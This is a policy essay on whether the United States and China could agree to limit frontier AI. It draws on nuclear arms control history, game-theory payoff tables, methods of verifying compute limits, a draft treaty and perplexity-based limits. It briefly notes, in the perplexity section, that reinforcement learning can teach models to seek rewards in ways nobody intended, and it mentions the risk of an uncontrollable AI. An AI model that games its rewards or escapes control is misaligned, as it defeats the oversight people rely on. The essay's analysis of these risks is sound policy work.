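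Solingen warns that broad sanctions and exclusion from international institutions can help uncompromising leaders unite a country behind them. She recommends rewarding the groups that favour openness and choosing penalties that fall on their opponents. In AI, those groups are hard to identify. American chip controls have hurt Chinese AI companies and helped the security officials who want China to make its own chips. But the companies want American chips to build frontier AI, so strengthening them might not produce restraint either. Safety researchers and the regulators who worry about losing control of AI are probably more useful allies.

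Support from Washington could easily harm Chinese scientists who want to slow AI development. If American officials praise one of them while Congress promises tighter chip controls, the scientist's rivals can call the proposed slowdown an attempt to contain China. Chinese support for American AI safety laws would be just as unwelcome to the politicians trying to pass them. A limit that applied equally to both countries would be easier to defend in each, as would technical work on dangers that both already recognise.

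It may also help to let the other government present restraint as its own idea. During the Kalahari crisis, Carter wrote to his national security adviser that he wanted no test, and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they had to: "Let them save face." South Africa did not test, though it later built nuclear bombs in secret. With AI, a government could let Beijing or Washington keep its story about the past, as long as it could check what that country was doing now.

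## Why rivals of similar strength sometimes agree to hold back

The United States and China can each hurt the other's AI projects, but neither depends on the other enough for pressure alone to make it stop. If both hold back, it will probably be because each expects to be better off that way than if neither did. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of their position. In only one of them would a government want to stop if it trusted its rival to stop too.

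### Two versions of the race

In both tables below, each government either races towards superintelligence or holds back. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

The usual description is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other.

| | China holds back | China races |
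|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still prefer to race.

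Facing this choice repeatedly can help the two governments hold back, because each can answer cheating by racing from then on. A government that cheats then gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 3 every round. With these numbers, cheating gains nothing as long as there is at least an even chance of another round. This no longer holds if one round could give the winner a permanent lead.

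Now suppose that racing might produce an AI system that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues consider this the new danger in an AI race, since earlier arms races already carried the risks of war and of being overtaken. Suppose also that each country would lose 10 points in such a disaster, whoever caused it, and that the chance of one is 20 per cent if one country races and 25 per cent if both do, because competition makes them hurry. The same choice then becomes a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare.

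| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each government now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that China will.

In this example, one game becomes the other when a government puts the chance of disaster from racing alone above 10 per cent. It has to believe this about its own project, because a government that thinks only foreign engineers would lose control still wants to be the one that races. Doubts about the value of winning can have the same effect. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spies to erase any lead quickly, which would make racing alone worth less than 4.

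Both governments also need to believe they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by holding back if the other does. If Beijing instead sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever Washington does, so Washington will race too.

Neither government seems to have reached that point. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a view close to the one in the first table. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND research institute project, Mazarr finds that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That expectation, rather than fear of losing control, could make Beijing more willing to accept a limit.

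### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international authority. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place.

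The two sides disagreed most seriously about who should give something up first. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this gave Washington a hidden veto, because it could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

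Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

Baruch also wanted to remove the veto that the five permanent members have in the UN Security Council for atomic violations, and Gromyko wanted to keep it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than the argument suggested, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. The commission adopted Baruch's plan 10-0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto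 in the Security Council then kept the plan from going any further.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but he may only have wanted to look reasonable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American officials expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

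Both governments therefore thought they would do better by continuing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have made a deal possible. One is equal strength in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

### The superpowers agree to stop everyone else

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) describes the argument that followed in Washington over whether to prevent all further proliferation, allow a few more allies to have the bomb, or learn to live with many nuclear-armed states. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had chosen to prevent further proliferation, and they promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together in the middle of the Cold War.

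The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this kind of agreement between rivals collusion. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) presents their theory alongside several criticisms. The theory starts from the trouble that France caused in NATO and China caused for Moscow. An ally with its own bomb is harder to influence. A superpower might accept losing some influence if only its own friends got the bomb, but its rival would respond by arming friends too. As an example, Coe cites President Kennedy's worry that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear help (Saunders and colleagues). If both superpowers armed their friends, both would lose influence and neither would gain much advantage, so they were better off stopping everybody else from getting the bomb.

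The superpowers also had to limit proliferation together. If Washington had restrained West Germany while Moscow armed its own allies, the Soviet Union would have gained from American restraint. Cooperation also spread the burden of enforcement, which Coe and Vaynman think was manageable only because most countries wanted a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes proliferation as many local prisoner's dilemmas between rivals. Many governments would do without a bomb if they were confident that their neighbour would too, and the superpowers could provide some of that confidence.

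The historian Leopoldo Nuti instead thinks the superpowers changed course mainly because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which made sharing weapons with allies much more dangerous. He adds that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. Miller gives most weight to the Chinese test, but Coe replies that Kennedy had already started discouraging allies from getting the bomb in 1961. These explanations are partly compatible. Vulnerability made every additional nuclear state more dangerous, and collusion explains why the two rivals needed each other's help to prevent new nuclear states.

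The NPT was easier for the superpowers to accept than the Baruch Plan because it set no limit on their own arsenals.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against incoming missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. A country might be tempted to strike first if its defences could stop most of the missiles its enemy had left, and the enemy would build more missiles to be safe. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, but Kosygin rejected it. By 1972 both countries were building defences and had missile forces of roughly similar strength, so each could expect the other to offset whatever it built.

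Under the terms set out in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A later change reduced this to one area. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not guide a defence of the interior. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them.

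These rules made cheating slow and visible. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The radar was years from working and could not defend a country by itself, so the United States had time to complain without abandoning the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

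Either party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia was much weaker. The United States wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and it no longer feared that Russia could afford a new arms race.

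### What restraint between equals seems to need

The three agreements suggest four conditions.

| Condition | Baruch Plan, 1946 | NPT, 1968 | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side is vulnerable if the competition continues | Mostly the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes |
| The two are roughly equal, or do not mind who is ahead | No | Yes, and it left their own weapons alone | Yes, but not by 2001 |
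| They can state the limit clearly | Partly | Yes: no new nuclear-armed states | Yes: numbers and places |
| Each can bear the cost if the other cheats | No | Usually | Yes |

Three cases are too few to test four conditions, especially since the conditions come from those same cases. The end of the ABM Treaty is slightly better evidence. When it ended, the limits were still clear and each side could still withstand cheating by the other, but the two sides were no longer equally strong.

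The United States and China are already mutually vulnerable in one sense, because each can destroy the other with nuclear weapons. An uncontrollable AI system would threaten both too. But in 1972 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, whereas governments still disagree about whether developers could lose control of AI at all. Superintelligence might also make vulnerability one-sided, if it could find an enemy's submarines or build a working missile defence. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fear of this could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

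The two countries are less equal in chips than in models. The same limit on both would restrict the United States more, since it has many more chips that it could otherwise use for large training runs. A limit proportional to each country's current chips would preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, warn that rivals cannot be expected to find such a proposal fair, citing the Baruch Plan as an example. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, much as Groves did in 1946.

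Being ahead matters less once extra capability stops bringing extra security. Nuclear weapons reach that point when a country can retaliate after any attack, because more warheads then add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious such point for AI. Rough equality between rivals therefore seems more important for an AI agreement than it was for a nuclear one, and rivals in AI are not yet roughly equal.

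A limit on AI would be hard to keep meaningful, even if it is easy to write down. Governments can count missiles and launchers, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting". A limit on FLOP would give the parties a number, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Baruch expected a similar problem and wanted his proposed authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless work. The ABM Treaty avoided some of the difficulty by regulating large objects that satellites could see. Data centres are the obvious equivalent, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips inside were doing.

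The harm from being cheated depends on how quickly AI improves. In the stag hunt above, holding back while the other country races is worth −1. If the winner could dictate terms and that payoff fell to −7, each government would need to be about 87 per cent sure that the other would hold back, rather than 33 per cent. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave time to notice cheating and respond. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development and reach superintelligence much faster. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon would roughly triple during the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required.

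Warnings about superintelligence may persuade a government that joint restraint would be best but is too risky to try. A government that expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful has more reason to fear losing control of it, and so to want an agreement, but also more reason to fear that a rival will cheat.

A narrow limit may be more realistic than a general halt. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that the superpowers' arms agreements usually covered one type of weapon or delivery system, with strong verification, and that they reached many of them during periods of intense distrust. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. His proposal would make the race safer but not slow it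 down, because he also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

### Could the two leaders restrain everyone but themselves?

The United States and China might find it easier to agree to limit other countries' AI projects than their own, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Between them they have most of the world's AI compute, and few countries could build a frontier model if both objected. Coe and Vaynman's argument about influence would also apply, because if each helps its allies reach the frontier, both could end up with allies that need them less.

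So far, the United States and China are competing for customers instead of agreeing to hold back. Washington promotes exports of American AI, and Chinese developers give away the weights of their best models. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe describes a similar period in the nuclear market. Suppliers competed intensely to sell nuclear technology in the 1950s, and by the 1970s, she recounts, this free market looked like an especially dangerous way for countries to get the bomb. The suppliers agreed on rules only after India tested a nuclear device.

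A club of this kind would do little about the main danger, because the most advanced projects belong to its two members. It could still lead to limits on those projects. On the day the NPT opened for signature in 1968, President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on limiting both countries' missiles, and those talks produced the ABM Treaty.

Other governments would probably object to a permanent ranking, as many did with the NPT. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of that treaty, recounts that it set New Year's Day 1967 as the cutoff for recognised nuclear powers and offered other countries peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament in return. According to *Into the bargain*, a thesis on the same negotiations, superpower cooperation was necessary but not sufficient for a deal, and countries without the bomb wrote some of their own preferences into the text. India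 still refused to join. At the 2022 review conference, Russia blocked agreement on next steps.

An AI club would offer its members less than a nuclear one does. Argentina could give up the bomb more easily if Brazil did, but neither has much reason to fear the other's frontier AI. Most governments worry more about what the United States and China will do with theirs, and an agreement that let those two continue would not make the others any safer. This weak incentive to join hardly matters at the frontier, because most countries can't afford to compete there. But if the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, which many countries can afford, the United States and China would need widespread voluntary compliance with a limit they were exceeding themselves.

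## Checking that a state has stopped

A promise to stop a frontier AI project is worth little to a rival that can't check it. The great power in the earlier worked example would stop only if it put the chance of its rival carrying on below 4 per cent, and no adversary's promise alone could make it that confident. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can lower its estimate of that chance. It also reduces the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth more than joint restraint, but a government that expects its rival to notice within weeks can't expect to race alone for long.

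### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start by asking why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. When two rivals both arm, they often end up poorer and no safer. If each let in the other's inspectors, neither would need to trust the other.

Their explanation is that inspectors checking for cheating may also learn where a state's weapons are, how well it guards them and what it lacks, all of which would help an attacker. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned.

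The earlier example of a late nuclear deal shows how these two needs can conflict. The deal with the faster programme held only if the opponent had at least a two-thirds chance of noticing cheating. A state can raise that chance by opening up, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible if opening up did not endanger the state. But if any inspection with more than an even chance of catching cheating also made an attack attractive, no level of inspection would suit both sides, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

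Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The disputes were mostly about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so he had reason to keep inspectors out whether or not he had weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active programmes.

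Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft, because only inspectors could have told whether a civilian factory was preparing to make bombers. Britain refused inspection partly because it would have shown how few weapons Britain had. In the 1980s, American negotiators first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

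Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics when arms control failed. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control are persuasive largely because governments won't accept inspection good enough to rule out cheating. This explanation is plausible for Iraq and the interwar years, but it explains less about the failure of the Baruch Plan, since Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb however discreet the inspectors were.

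### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins except in types and amounts that have a peaceful justification. The ban has to depend on purpose, because a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine can also grow it for a bomb. The treaty provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

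The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme just as the Biological Weapons Convention was coming into force. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including smallpox, plague and anthrax. Former participants recall a widespread belief that the Americans had only hidden their own programme. The American programme had ended, but the Soviet government had no inspectors who could confirm it.

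In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions the next year, but some respected American scientists found the official story plausible, and outside investigators could not visit the site. In the 1990s, researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

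Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts evaded questions and restricted access. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

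Members later negotiated an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. That objection includes both halves of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

An agreement that banned AI development only for dangerous purposes would be about as hard to check. Satellites could photograph Soviet laboratories but could not show what the scientists inside intended, and Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how states want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A broader ban is easier to check but gives up more of those uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have checked compliance, but the powers would have had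 to do without cars.

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect. Frontier training has needed tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, while a dangerous germ can grow in ordinary equipment. Inspectors can count chips without judging anyone's purpose. The same approach has worked with dual-use chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their weapons plants, and Scher and colleagues report that most of the 97 declared plants are verifiably gone.

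### What outsiders could observe

| Method | Detects | Misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | New chips and their first buyers | Smuggled and resold chips, and older stock | Makers have records, but governments share no register |
| Power and heat | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | In use |
| Declared training runs | The size and methods of reported runs | Unreported runs | Some laws require reports, but rivals cannot check them |
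| On-chip records | Work that does not match a declaration | Older chips, and chips whose owners have tampered with them | Secure versions are probably years away |
| Inspectors | The chips present and how they are connected | Secret sites | Long used for nuclear plants, but not for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Some legal protection in the United States, very little in China |
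| Intelligence | Plans, purchases and hidden sites | Whatever the target hides well | In use, but hard to share without exposing sources |

Chip sales are a good place to start because so few factories make the best chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking each new chip from the factory to the data centre and monitoring the makers of fast memory. This would miss chips already in use, and Huawei's output would be difficult to count without Beijing's help.

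*Power and heat* reveal the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the figures given earlier, 1,000 H100s draw less than a megawatt before cooling, no more than many ordinary factories use.

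A data centre's power use and heat do not show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Training has usually required much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a device that measured only the traffic on the cables might distinguish the two without reading any data, like the missile sensor. That difference may not last. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. It spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

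For a declared training run, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP used. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to see whether the results matched. European law already requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is a government supervising companies rather than one state checking a rival.

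*On-chip records* would show what a chip had been doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent state afraid of being caught. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Even with good records, someone would first have to locate the chips, because an owner can decline to install the software.

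Inspectors could follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Whistleblowers could matter even more, as they did with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group whose members often know one another. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would risk a long prison sentence or worse.

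Several of these methods could make a state easier to attack or steal from. A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets, and an inspector might steal a model's weights or a valuable algorithm. Military data centres would be especially sensitive, but inspecting them less strictly for that reason would make them the obvious place to cheat. On-chip records might ease the trade-off between verification and security the most, because a chip could report one fact without revealing the rest, but they are among the methods least ready for use.

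### Why limits on compute wear out

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would need only 10²⁴, the most their treaty would allow, a little over four years later. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself, or roughly two years' progress.

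Advancing the frontier already seems to depend less on ever-larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less. These models included some that advanced the frontier. An inspector who looked only for runs larger than those of 2025 would have missed them.

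As the compute requirement falls, training can also be done in smaller buildings. About 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and it is unclear whether anyone could find a site that small. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it hid 1 per cent of them, it would have 20,000, enough for 20 such sites. In three months, each site could do three times the permitted amount of computation, and all 20 together could do about 60 times the permitted amount. However, training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, and the data traffic between them might reveal them.

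Hidden projects of that size would still be smaller than those in an open race. If the limit had held since 2025, a state that cheated might gain a real lead, but its rival would have far more chips in monitored data centres and could resume training once it discovered the cheating.

### The draft treaty and the problem of ending it

The most detailed attempt to deal with these difficulties is a draft proposal that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Besides the limits already described, the proposal would prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Either country's inspectors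 could refuse approval, which would protect each country from the other but also let each block the other's harmless work.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many companies and universities. Under favourable assumptions, a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

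The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise soon make the compute limits too loose. This is probably its weakest part. Inspectors can interview researchers and check that approved runs contain no new methods, but researchers can develop ideas without a data centre until they need to test them. Verifying such a ban would be more like verifying the Biological Weapons Convention than a limit on battleships.

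Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, so the right to own chips under supervision would be a reason to join. Scher and colleagues think global coverage is essential because if only the United States and China stopped, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan could accept inspection without formally joining, as it does for nuclear materials.

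Chip consolidation makes the security problem worse. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other states could more easily disable chips in known places if enforcement went that far. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that the same vulnerability is also a reason for a state to refuse to sign. The draft offers some protection, such as forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away, but it cannot make a data centre's location secret again.

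A treaty also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, surveys agreements including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. None of them contains a test for when members have achieved their purpose and can drop the limits. The paper considers letting members raise a compute limit in steps as AI becomes safer. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the time preparing to race. Governments might reject the verdict of a council of experts, although it could judge the danger more accurately.

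The paper recommends limits that hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The paper bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, for a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up. The figure is less suitable for a departing member, which under Scher and colleagues' draft would still have its chips and could start a large run as soon as the notice expired. They acknowledge this risk, and note that a country without existing chips and factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed.

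### Where to draw the line

If better algorithms undermine a limit on compute, governments might limit what the models can do instead. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar limit for companies in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal measurements of *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

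A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct one a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. For a text of n pieces, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

The logarithm of this number is the *loss*, and lower is better for both. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

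Unlike FLOP, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who prefers it to compute for this reason. Tracking perplexity also helps in estimating how soon a limit could start to matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the models would reach in one year a limit that seemed seven years away at the old rate.

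Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argued that developers could game a loss limit, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek rewards in ways nobody intended.

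Pachocki conceded four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Among them are that developers' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

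No other measure fully solves the problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no scale like temperature's, where every degree is the same size. Every available number measures something related to ability, and a developer under pressure can improve the ability without changing the number.

Rival governments would find perplexity harder to use as a check than companies that volunteer their figures. An inspector would need a secret test text, because a developer who knew the text could prepare a model to do badly on it. The inspector could run the test inside the developer's data centre and take away only a single number, so the security risk would be modest. But the developer might offer an inferior model and hide its best one. Anthropic's published figures include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, and 机器之心 notes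 that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model.

Perplexity might work better for adjusting a compute limit than as a limit itself. Inspectors could test the models from approved training runs. If perplexity fell while FLOP stayed the same, the parties would have evidence that algorithms had improved and that they should lower the limit. Inspectors would need separate tests for gains from reinforcement learning.

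## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. American officials add that the two presidents want some "minimum guardrails" and want humans involved in major military decisions. The two countries have not agreed on any limit to frontier AI that an inspector could check, and none of this obliges either government to train smaller models or delay training.

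### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table". The talks produced no joint statement or project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American chip controls.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recall that the United States sent technical experts to the talks while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

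After President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides had negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement is therefore weak evidence that diplomacy can change what a government does with AI.

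The Trump administration at first showed little interest in more talks. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and said it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could protect their systems, but none was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request.

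### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

American officials confirmed this only informally. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (groups such as terrorists and criminals). Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but they were hard to agree on with a competitor. Four months later, nobody had signed anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

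### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

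Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published terms. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version, which sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

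The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same, but it says "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI). Since Washington uses it for AI in general, an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary model.

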